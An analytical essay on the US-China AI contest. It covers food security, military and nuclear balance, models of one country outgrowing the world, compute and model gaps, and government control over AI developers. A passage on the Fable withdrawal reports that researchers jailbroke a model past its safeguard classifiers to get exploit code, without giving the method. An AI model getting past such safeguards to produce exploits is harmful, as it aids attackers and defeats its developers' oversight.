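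Ferguson similarly expects military power, apart from nuclear weapons, to depend on drone production, AI, training data and a government's ability to reorganise its armed forces. He considers China the most obvious beneficiary because it dominates drone manufacturing and has fewer old weapons programmes to protect. But he points out that China has not fought a war since 1979 and so lacks combat data for training military AI. The United States has more recent combat experience and could learn from Ukraine.

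Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute also sees the contest as industrial, but he thinks the decisive product is computing power. In an August 2026 interview with Faster, Please!, a newsletter and podcast, he argued that even as models become more efficient, using them widely will still take vast numbers of chips. On this view, China's factories matter less than its shortage of AI chips. Ferguson's account of future war partly supports this objection, since he expects AI models in very large data centres to control the biggest drone forces. China might be able to build more drones than it could coordinate well. Cheap chips inside each drone would reduce the problem by letting the drones do more on their own.

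If AI gives its owner a decisive advantage in software, cyberattacks or research within a few years, the American lead in chips will matter most. Factories will matter more if that advantage takes longer or depends on producing large numbers of machines. The International Federation of Robotics expects annual robot installations to grow from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, or about 7% a year. That forecast assumes ordinary business growth and would be far too low if robots began to build robots on a large scale.

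China's factories also need foreign customers. Rhodium Group argues that Chinese consumers and companies cannot buy everything the country's industry makes, so the United States and its allies could leave China with idle factories by excluding Chinese connected devices from their markets. That would be a serious commercial weakness, but in a war the Chinese government could use the idle factories to make weapons.

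## Food supply and military strength

A state with a secure food supply can hold out longer under pressure, and a strong military helps it coerce others. The United States and China grow more than half of the world's maize and account for about 45% of its military spending, but food production and military power are less concentrated in the two countries than AI chips are. India and the European Union grow wheat on a similar scale to China, Brazil grows far more soybeans than the United States or China, and Russia has more usable nuclear warheads than the two combined.

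### Who grows the world's food

| Share of world total | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Maize | 33% | 23% |
| Soybeans | 27% | About 5% |
| Wheat | 5% | 17% |
| Rice | About 1% | Just over a quarter |
| Meat | About an eighth | About a quarter |

The maize shares use US Department of Agriculture (USDA) projections for the 2025/26 season of 427 million tonnes for the United States, republished by Rice News Today (2025), and 300 million for China, reported by Hallick in *Even more corn in China, Brazil say attachés*. Tridge's *Global corn supply is reduced by USDA despite record production* (2025) gives the world total as about 1,287 million. The American soybean share comes from USDA's *Oilseeds* (2026), which forecasts 121 million tonnes out of 442 million for 2026/27. The wheat row compares the 2026 American harvest and China's 2025 crop with the 828 million tonnes the world will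 use this season. The other figures are rough.

The United States has a large surplus of food, even in a poor year. USDA's *World Agricultural Supply and Demand Estimates* (2026) reports that this year's American wheat crop is the smallest since 1970, but forecasts that farmers will export nearly half of it. In November, USDA cut its forecast for the maize crop to 15.9 billion bushels (about 404 million tonnes), according to DTN Progressive Farmer's *USDA Lowers Corn Yield to 179.6 BPA* (2026). About a fifth of that should be exported.

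China uses nearly all the grain it grows and imports large quantities of soybeans. UkrAgroConsult expected these imports to reach 106 million tonnes in 2025/26, about a quarter of the world's soybean harvest. Chinese mills crush the beans into cooking oil and protein-rich meal for pigs and poultry.

If those imports stopped, meat and cooking oil would become scarce, but China would probably avoid famine. It grows about 310 kilograms of maize and wheat per person each year, in addition to rice, and a person can get enough calories from roughly 250 kilograms of grain a year. The government would have to slaughter many animals and give people grain that now goes to livestock.

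Many other countries could also feed themselves or their neighbours. USDA (2025) put the European Union's wheat crop at 142 million tonnes, India's at 118 million and Russia's at 87 million. Russia should export 40 million tonnes this season, its lowest in five years but twice as much as the United States. A country in dispute with both the United States and China could therefore still buy wheat, if ships could reach it.

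### Keeping farms running under pressure

A large harvest makes a country secure only if its farmers can produce another one, and for that they need diesel for tractors, harvesters and lorries. A fuel shortage at harvest time can ruin a crop within weeks, because ripe crops rot if farmers can't bring them in.

Fertiliser shortages take longer to affect the food supply. Factories make nitrogen fertiliser from natural gas or coal, and crops suffer in the first season without nitrogen fertiliser. Phosphate and potash come from mines, and good soil may hold enough of both to last a season or more. The United States has plenty of natural gas but imports most of its potash, mainly from Canada. China can make nitrogen fertiliser from its own coal but imports much of its potash and most of its oil.

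Farmers who grow hybrid maize also have to buy new seed every year, because seed saved from a hybrid crop produces a poorer harvest. Their machines need spare parts and, increasingly, working software. Modern tractors steer by satellite, and manufacturers or dealers can lock some of them remotely. After Russian soldiers stole farm machinery from a dealer in the Ukrainian city of Melitopol in 2022, the dealer disabled it remotely. An enemy with very capable AI might find ways to disable the machinery on thousands of farms, or the fertiliser plants and fuel depots that supply them. Farms with older machines would be harder to disrupt.

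Food gets very little attention in writing about AI and national power. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, lists nine constraints on the AI race, including chip factories, electricity, engineers and public opposition, but not food. Charles Ferguson, whose essay on drones is cited in the discussion of factories, also leaves food out of his four determinants of future military power. The omission is reasonable in an analysis of the contest to train the best model, because a food shortage is unlikely to decide it. It is harder to justify in an analysis of a long blockade or of resistance to a captured state, because either could last through several harvests.

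### Soybeans as a bargaining chip

In their trade dispute, China has used its food purchases as leverage more effectively than the United States has used its food sales. China can hurt American farmers, an important political group, by buying elsewhere.

China promised to buy American soybeans as part of the October 2025 truce, which also suspended some of its rare earth controls. *The Xi-Trump Summit* (Huld, 2026) reports that China committed to buying 12 million tonnes by the end of 2025, which it did, and 25 million tonnes a year from 2026 to 2028. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the White House announced that China would also buy at least $17 billion of other American farm products each year. China's commerce ministry confirmed a general expansion of farm trade but not that figure. As a further concession, China renewed the import licences of 425 American beef facilities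 for five years. Their beef had been kept out of China because the licences had expired.

According to ChinaTechNews' *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said by September that China had kept to its soybean commitment but was behind on the $17 billion. American officials also complained that rare earth deliveries were falling short. Beijing can gradually slow its purchases, as it can its mineral licences, without openly breaking the truce.

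The soybean commitment equals about a fifth of the American crop and less than a quarter of China's imports. Brazil is an alternative supplier, and USDA's *Brazil Soybeans* forecast a record harvest there of 178 million tonnes in 2025/26. Brazilian mills crush about 58 million tonnes for oil and meal, according to Argus Media (2026). That leaves roughly 120 million tonnes, more than China's total imports.

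China would still have some difficulty replacing every American shipment, because Brazil has other customers, including the European Union, and most of its new crop arrives early in the year, while American farmers harvest in the autumn. But Brazilian farmers have expanded their soybean area by 20% in four years, and UkrAgroConsult reports that the Brazilian government plans to turn more degraded pasture into farmland. An American embargo would raise the price of Chinese pork, but the United States could not use soybeans to force a major concession on AI unless Brazil joined the embargo.

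American farmers have some alternative buyers too. In September 2025, advance sales of American maize for the new season were the second highest ever, even though China was buying none. Soybean growers have fewer large customers to turn to.

A naval blockade would be much more dangerous for China than an embargo because it could also stop Brazilian soybeans and imported oil, but it would be an act of war against a nuclear power.

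### Military spending

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) estimates that governments spent $2.89 trillion on their armed forces in 2025. The United States spent $954 billion, or 33% of the total, and China about $336 billion, or 12%. Russia came third with $190 billion, or 6.6%.

The American lead in military spending is shrinking. The United States spent 3.2 times as much as China in 2024 and 2.8 times as much in 2025. China has increased its military spending for 31 years in a row, while American spending fell by 7.5% in 2025. Most of that fall came from a cut in military aid to other countries, which SIPRI counts as spending by the donor, so the fall is weak evidence about the strength of America's own forces.

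These comparisons use market exchange rates, which understate what China gets for its money. Soldiers' pay, construction and many Chinese-made weapons cost less than their American equivalents. If everything the Chinese military bought cost half as much as in the United States, its budget would be worth about $670 billion at American prices, or 70% of American spending. This estimate is probably too high, because imported parts are no cheaper for China. The United States also has commitments around the world, while China can concentrate its forces near Taiwan.

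Other countries account for 55% of military spending, but many of them are American allies that rely on American weapons. SIPRI (2026) estimates in its yearbook summary that the United States supplied 42% of the world's exports of major arms from 2021 to 2025, while China supplied less than 6%.

Ukraine's experience suggests that a country trying to hold out depends heavily on outside supply. Ukraine spent about $84 billion on its military in 2025, which was 40% of its economic output but less than half of what Russia spent. It also received major arms from at least 36 countries, mostly as aid. A country resisting a captured United States would be fighting its allies' largest arms supplier, so it might run short of missiles and spare parts even if it had plenty of soldiers and aircraft.

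### Russia's nuclear arsenal

| January 2026 | Usable warheads | Of which deployed | Share of world's usable warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 45% |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 38% |
| China | 620 | About 34 | 6% |
| France | 290 | 280 | 3% |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 | 2% |
| India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea | 510 | About 12 | 5% |

These estimates come from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the latest SIPRI yearbook. Usable warheads exclude retired ones waiting to be dismantled. Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The figures have become less certain because the United States and Russia stopped exchanging data on their nuclear forces in 2023. New START, the last treaty limiting those forces, expired in February 2026.

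Russia's nuclear arsenal makes it the largest exception to the dominance of the United States and China. Charles Ferguson points out that Russia is weak in every part of the AI industry, from chips to models. It could nevertheless destroy the cities and data centres of both countries. China's arsenal is growing faster than any other, but SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) notes that even 1,000 Chinese warheads in 2030 would be only about a quarter of Russia's present stockpile.

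Washington and Beijing therefore could not safely use force to make Russia obey an agreement on AI. But Russia's nuclear weapons would be much less useful for getting anything from either government. Niall Ferguson recalls Henry Kissinger's 1957 argument that a threat of all-out nuclear war lacks credibility because carrying it out would be so disastrous. Russia can deter an invasion this way, but few people would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over access to AI chips.

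Russia's nuclear forces have serious problems. Its new Sarmat missile is more than eight years behind schedule and has failed most of its test launches. In June 2025 Ukraine used over 100 smuggled drones to attack Russian airbases and reportedly damaged about a third of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers. But bomber bases hold only about 200 of Russia's deployed warheads. Nearly 1,600 others are on land-based and submarine-launched missiles, so the raid did little to reduce Russia's ability to retaliate.

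### Could AI prevent nuclear retaliation?

Nuclear deterrence depends on *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate after a surprise attack. Some warheads have to survive, someone with authority has to order their use, the order has to reach the crews, and the missiles have to get past any defences. A country with a large lead in AI could try to interfere at each of these stages.

Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that superintelligent AI could allow its owner to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. Better sensors and analysis might reveal quiet submarines and mobile missile launchers, tiny drones might sabotage them, and improved missile defences might stop the few missiles that remained. These methods would work better together, since a defence that would fail against a thousand missiles might stop ten.

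The main objection is that the attack would have to work almost perfectly the first time. If it destroyed 99% of Russia's deployed warheads, 18 would remain. Kristensen and Korda estimate that Russia has about 704 warheads deployed on submarines, with around 11 of its 13 submarines available at any time, so missing one submarine would leave an average of 64 warheads. Seawater blocks radar and most light, so submarine hunters rely largely on sound. AI can find faint patterns in the recordings, but only in sounds that reached a microphone. The attacker would probably need vast numbers of new sensors, and building and placing them would take time and might alert the target.

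A threatened country can also prepare to launch its missiles before they are hit. The US Defense Department believes that China is moving toward this. China's early-warning satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Launching on warning would make the missiles' locations less useful to an attacker, but it would also leave Chinese leaders only minutes to decide whether a warning was real. An AI lead could therefore make accidental nuclear war more likely even if it never made a disarming strike possible.

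An American lead in AI would probably threaten China's ability to retaliate well before it threatened Russia's, because China keeps most of its warheads in storage and has only six submarines that carry nuclear missiles. To use a lead in AI to threaten America's ability to retaliate, China would have to overcome about 970 American warheads deployed on submarines.

Better models alone are therefore unlikely to defeat a large nuclear arsenal. The leader would also have to use them to build sensors, drones and missile defences faster than its rival could respond. SIPRI cites an estimate of $1.2 trillion for just one such project, the planned American national missile shield known as Golden Dome. An industrial explosion could make these projects much cheaper and faster, which would considerably strengthen Aschenbrenner's argument.

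AI seems to have a modest role in nuclear forces for now. Kristensen and Korda describe a general assumption that governments use it mainly for maintenance, training and routine monitoring, not to choose targets or authorise launches. Secrecy makes this hard to confirm.

### How armed force comes to depend on compute

AI already has a much larger role in conventional war. Charles Ferguson reports that Ukrainian forces use it to find targets almost in real time from satellite images, drone video, hacked security cameras and mobile phones. He says they hit 180,000 Russian military targets in May 2026, about 5,800 a day. Human analysts would struggle to examine enough images to keep up that pace. Defenders have even less time, since people cannot assign a weapon to each of several thousand incoming drones before the drones arrive.

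An army that uses AI needs computing power in several places. Developers train the models in data centres, possibly years before a war and in another country. During the fighting, other computers combine reports and images from the whole front, and commanders lose this help if an enemy destroys the computers or cuts the connection. If a foreign company owns these computers, the company's government might be able to order it to end the service. Chips inside drones can keep working when the enemy jams the drones' radio links, but they have much less computing power than a data centre.

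Ferguson concludes that AI favours major powers because they can afford the largest data centres and drone forces. The wars he discusses do not clearly support this conclusion. Ukraine has held off Russia, and he describes this year's war between the United States and Iran as an American defeat. He blames both outcomes on the larger power's badly run and outdated military, and expects a great power that reformed its forces to do much better. That is plausible, but no reformed great power has yet done so in a war.

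He also accepts that many smaller countries will be able to build significant AI drone forces, because drone designs, explosives, chips and open-weight models are already too widespread to control. The United States and China would have the greatest advantage in large campaigns that need constant central computing, and a smaller one against a defender whose drones could find their own targets. Such drones would also reduce the number of soldiers who could stop an illegal seizure of power by refusing to fight.

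## Could one country's lead grow into dominance?

Neither the United States nor China produces enough today to dominate everyone else. Advanced AI could change that by making economies grow much faster, and fastest in the country that is already ahead. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) tentatively concludes that the leader could outgrow all other countries combined without attacking anyone, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop them from copying its technology.

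### Why accelerating growth favours the leader

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling their output about every 30 years. When two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes stay fixed. If one is eight times as large as the other and both double, it is still eight times as large.

Davidson expects growth to accelerate once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work. An automated economy could build more workers as well as more machines, whereas today's economies can build only the machines. Building more robots and factories would by itself produce fast exponential growth, since twice as many robot factories can build twice as many new ones. If the larger economy also does more research, and that research makes factories more productive, the growth rate itself would rise.

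A simple equation covers both cases:

dY/dt = aY¹⁺ᵇ

Here Y is output, t is time in years, a sets the overall pace, and b is the strength of the feedback from size to growth. The economy's growth rate is aYᵇ. If b is zero, that rate is just a, whatever the economy's size. If b is above zero, larger economies grow faster, and each economy speeds up as it grows. For an economy that starts with output Y₀, the solution is:

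Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − abY₀ᵇt)^(1/b)

Suppose two economies have sizes 1 and 0.6, roughly the ratio of America's output to China's at market exchange rates, and a is 0.03.

| | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| After 30 years, b = 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| After 30 years, b = 0.5 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| After 30 years, b = 1 | 10 | 1.3 | 7.7 |

When b is 1, the larger economy starts out growing at 3% a year and the smaller at 1.8%. After 30 years, they are growing at 30% and about 4% a year.

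The example assumes that the two countries neither trade nor copy from each other, and that both turn size into growth equally well. Nobody knows the right value of b, and the table shows how much the result depends on it. The equation also cannot hold for long, because when b is 1 the larger economy's output becomes infinite after 33 years. Physical limits would slow growth well before then.

Copying matters most. If copying raised the smaller country's a from 0.03 to 0.05, both economies would grow at the same rate and the ratio would stay at 1.7. China has grown faster than the United States for decades, largely by adopting existing technology. China's economy is already the larger one after adjusting for its lower prices, so it is not obvious which country should have the 1 in this example.

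Davidson's argument depends on output eventually doubling at least every couple of years, but he notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much.

### Trade and the need for half of world output

Countries that trade grow together, so their growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it stopped trading with other countries, they could still trade with each other, and with b at 1 their bloc would initially grow three times as fast. A country therefore needs more than half of world output at the start to outgrow everyone else.

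Davidson thinks an AI lead could take the United States past that point. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. He presumably multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight, since eight times the current American share of about a quarter would exceed 100%. But Britain started from a tiny share and, by the usual historical estimates, peaked at around a tenth, so its rise is weak evidence that a country could go from a quarter to well over half.

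An alliance has an easier task, because the United States and its allies already produce more than half of the world's output. China could also pass the threshold if it led in AI, especially if building very capable AI required a huge industrial effort.

No country can make everything it needs, so leaving the trading system would be expensive. Davidson imagines a sudden break that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. If the United States produced more than half of world output before the break, it would still do so afterward. If its output then doubled every year, it would return to its previous level in about 19 months. The United States could also separate gradually, or use the threat of leaving to negotiate terms that preserved its lead.

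This reply works only if the losses are about equal. A country that lost access to Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chip factories could lose much of the AI it was counting on for growth, while countries with less AI would have less to lose. The United States would probably need its allies to join it, so it is more plausible that a bloc would outgrow the rest of the world than that a single country would.

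### Can the leader stop others from copying?

Davidson finds *technological diffusion*, the spread of a leader's methods to others, the most convincing objection. Followers can copy each new technology the leader had to discover, buy it and take it apart, or steal it. When OpenAI announced o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, even the published graph of its performance helped competitors build something similar.

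Chinese developers also learn directly from American models through *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of doing this, although analysts also credit the companies' own efficiency gains for their progress.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether such methods can make up for having a tenth of a competitor's compute. Distillation seems to help most. About 4 billion tokens (word fragments) were enough to transfer much of the ability of DeepSeek's R1 model to smaller models, and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. A smaller model trained on R1's answers scored 94% on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97%, but on a test of graduate-level science it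 scored 62% to R1's 72%. Epoch AI's rough guess is that a developer using distillation can come close to the best models with several times less compute, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it.

Copying an invention also takes time. Academics needed about seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A new training run can take another three months.

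The leading country could slow diffusion by keeping its best models to itself, but its companies would have strong reasons to sell abroad. AI that does mental work is most valuable alongside workers, machines and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. In Davidson's example, an American AI system tells workers in a German factory how to build advanced robots. Those robots would be in Germany and would build the next generation there. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that made Americans richer, and would risk losing the customers to Chinese companies.

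Forethought gives two cases in which a government might make the effort anyway. The United States and its allies could extend their controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries, or a small group that had seized power could pursue dominance for its own sake. Davidson remains unsure whether diffusion would keep the leader's bloc below 90% of world output.

Members of a bloc might also fear that excluding others would set a precedent for excluding some of them later. If 100 people each controlled an equal part of the economy, 51 of them could trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could forbid part of its economy to break away. The second reply is stronger, but it applies only to a country that produces more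 than half of world output by itself.

### Unclaimed resources in space

Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that collected much of the rest would have vastly more energy than its rivals, and Davidson suggests that this could make a temporary lead permanent. Without new resources, the leader would eventually run out of technology to discover, and its rivals would catch up. If it took 90% of the solar system's resources while it had 90% of world output, they could no longer catch up.

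It is less clear that space could create dominance in the first place. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, especially if other countries saw what was at stake and hurried to claim a share. The leader would gain more if the first country to arrive could keep everyone else out. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory in space, but it would be hard to enforce against a country that far ahead.

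### How fast could robots build robots?

The argument that one country could outgrow the rest of the world depends on an industrial explosion, in which robots build more robots. Davidson estimates that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the work people can do) arrives. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill describe three stages, in which AI first directs human workers, then robots and factories build more of themselves without human workers, and finally machines build things atom by atom. They discuss doubling times as short as a week, but those would require technology that does not exist.

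Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar estimate of about a year without assuming any new technology beyond AGI. He combined the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, with records of each industry's equipment and buildings. He then calculated how fast the economy could grow if robots and computer chips replaced human workers and everything it made was reinvested. Even with construction delays, output doubled in well under two years. If people consumed half of the output, it doubled every 20 months.

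Today, more factories are of little use without more people to work in them. Robots would remove that limit cheaply, which is the main reason growth would differ from today's. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock and replaced labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

Growth would be slower at first. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again, because power stations need so much capital. The tables also describe an economy that can buy imports, so a country cut off from imported parts might not reach these rates.

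Robot production is still small. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, with output doubling every 6 months, and 81,000 four-legged robots, with output doubling every 10 months. They made 570,000 robot arms, which do most factory work, but that output doubled only every eight years. In the most comparable historical cases, such as mobilisation for the Second World War, a surge in demand made production grow 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast. A similar surge would cut the doubling time for four-legged robots to between five and eight months, with people still running the factories.

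Binder's economy grows very fast but exponentially. This matters for Davidson's argument because a leader would not extend its lead over a rival that followed at the same pace. A country with a two-year head start would have four times its rival's production, and that ratio would stay constant. For the ratio to keep growing, the leader would also need better technology than the follower, or growth that accelerated with size.

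A single company could in theory outgrow the world too, if it briefly had a monopoly on the best AI. Davidson imagines it buying $1 trillion of physical capital, which then doubles every month. After nine months it would have $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If capital doubled only once a year, overtaking the rest of the world would take almost nine years, and the monopoly would probably have ended long before then.

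### American chips or Chinese factories?

The United States is more likely to have the first AI capable of running an automated economy, but China has more factories for it to run. By Binder's estimate, China's manufacturing output, about 1.6 times that of the United States, is worth a head start of about eight months if output doubles every year. China also installs nine times as many industrial robots, which would be worth a little over three years if robots were the main constraint. A six-month American lead in AI would not make up for either advantage.

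This calculation leaves out the factories of America's allies, which would more than cancel China's advantage in manufacturing if they were available. It also leaves out the chips needed to control the robots. China might have plenty of robots but too little computing power to run them well, and Ryan Fedasiuk favours the United States for a similar reason.

Those who think China has the advantage point to how quickly it puts AI to use. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes how Chinese developers publish cheap open-weight models that spread widely, and use what they learn from that adoption to improve later models. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Luong argues that this strategy reinforces China's industrial strength.

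Davidson and MacAskill also discuss whether authoritarian governments could win the industrial race even after losing the race to AGI. Such a government could direct land, power and capital to robot factories with less concern for local opposition, which has already delayed American data centres. It would still need to build its own AGI or copy someone else's. The time this took would be the American head start, so the industrial race also depends on how quickly AGI spreads to other countries.

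### From a country's share to one project's lead

A country's chips are not all used to train one model unless someone pools them. *Why America Wins*, written by the AI Futures Project in 2025, explains how a country with a five-to-one lead in compute could have a much smaller lead for its best-equipped project.

The group estimated that in 2024 the United States had 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China 15%, and expected those shares to last through 2027. It also expected American companies to keep competing, which would leave the largest American project with 15–20% of the world's compute. In the group's scenario, China begins pooling its chips in 2026 and puts two-thirds of them, or 10% of the world total, into one national effort. The largest American project is only 1.5 to 2 times as large, and China stays three to six months behind through 2028.

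The group doubted that China's large supply of researchers could make up the difference, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In its model, even a thousandfold increase in top research talent speeds up progress only 25-fold. It also argued that companies in both countries keep learning one another's methods, which limits how far any of them can fall behind.

As of late 2026, the forecast for American compute looks about right. The United States has received 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022, and OpenAI alone was using 10–15% of the world's cumulative total at the end of 2025. China's share is about 10%, lower than the group expected. If China pooled two-thirds of its compute in one project, an American project with 15–20% of the world total would be two to three times as large.

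There is no public sign that China has pooled its chips. The technology outlet ITHome reported that Moonshot, Alibaba, Zhipu and Tencent all had their own models in the November 2026 rankings from Arena, a site where users choose between anonymous answers. A secret national project could also exist, but it would compete with these companies for the same scarce chips.

The AI Futures Project expected the decisive period to come in 2027 and 2028. If it comes in the 2030s instead, the group thinks China will be in a strong position.

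### How far behind are Chinese models?

The forecast of a three-to-six-month gap was slightly too low. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one score, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has since tested several Chinese models, and in May 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier in December.

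Estimates of how many months Chinese models trail American ones depend partly on how the gap is defined. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that comparing a Chinese model with the nearest American model above it can give a different answer from comparing it with the nearest one below. The blogger prefers to fit a trend line to each country's models and measure the distance between the lines, although this can hide a sudden jump.

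Moonshot's Kimi K3 looked like such a jump in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models in Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it was far behind in hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in browser software, it never became able to run code of its choice, while the best models did on about 20.

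GLM-5.2 shows the same unevenness. It scored almost as well as the best American models on school mathematics competitions, where nearly every strong model now gets close to full marks. On a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 42%, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5 and 80% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. A developer cannot train on a private test, so the CAISI result is probably better evidence of general ability.

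Reports that China has almost caught up tend to rely on a percentage. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives the gap as 2.7%, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at about 3%. Small percentages can hide large differences. In Arena's ranking for the week of November 16, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3, was in 22nd place with 1,488 points, 2.6% below the leader's 1,527. On Arena's scale, that difference means users would prefer the leader about 56% of the time. Epoch AI notes that users preferred GPT-5 to its much smaller version, GPT-5-mini, at about the same rate.

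Analysts also disagree about whether the gap is growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasts CAISI's finding that the gap is widening with independent measurements that show it roughly constant. It suggests that the agency may have a political agenda. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that the gap could reach nine months as export controls tighten and American companies crack down on distillation. These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, so they miss any that American developers keep private.

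A gap of several months is small for a country with about seven times its rival's compute, which suggests that diffusion has been strong so far. The same gap would matter much more in an industrial explosion. If China's output followed America's path seven months later, the United States would have 1.5 times China's output if output doubled every year, but 128 times if it doubled every month. AI could also lengthen the gap by speeding up research in the companies that can run the most copies of the best models. But if the gap stayed at seven months, the United States would have only seven months to use each advantage before China reached the same level, and China would have its nuclear weapons throughout.

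## What each government can command through law and ownership

The US government owns very little of the AI computing power in the country, but it can give orders to the companies that own the rest. In June 2026 it made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide by sending the company a letter. The Chinese government decides which AI services its public can use, and this year it made Chinese companies wait months for American chips that the US government had allowed them to buy. Neither government can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights.

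### How capacity becomes power

A government can inspect a data centre, cut its power, or require a licence before a company builds or sells something. American law makes it difficult for the government to seize a company's property. When President Truman took over the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress. But the Defense Production Act lets a president require a company to fill government orders before others, which might give the military priority in using a cloud company's chips.

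Officials can apply less direct pressure through export law and government spending. They can also ask for something informally, and a company that expects to need their goodwill later may well agree. This is easier when there are few companies. Five American hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind make most of the leading models.

### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

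In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. President Trump responded on June 2 with an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order required agencies to develop classified tests of hacking ability, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing.

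A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable was for the public and had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

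The two sides disagree about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites David Sacks, a former White House adviser, who said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused. Sacks compared the result to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that every other model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this comparison, but if it is right, withdrawing Fable did little to keep the technique from attackers.

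On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

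The government let a list of American organisations use Mythos again on June 26, then lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also trained a new safeguard, which it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It promised government testers earlier access and a share of its computing power.

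### Licensing without a licensing law

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on June 26, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of partners. The administration cleared a broad launch in July.

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the Trump administration's steps on new AI models a de facto licensing system. He argues this at more length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. In his view, no single step amounted to licensing, but together the steps let the president set the standard for new models, choose who gets them early and decide when the public does. Companies take part "voluntarily" after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but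 has not published it, so outsiders do not know which models it covers.

Conner's think tank is on the left, but some conservatives agree with him. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, argues in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the June order was an involuntary preapproval system from the start.

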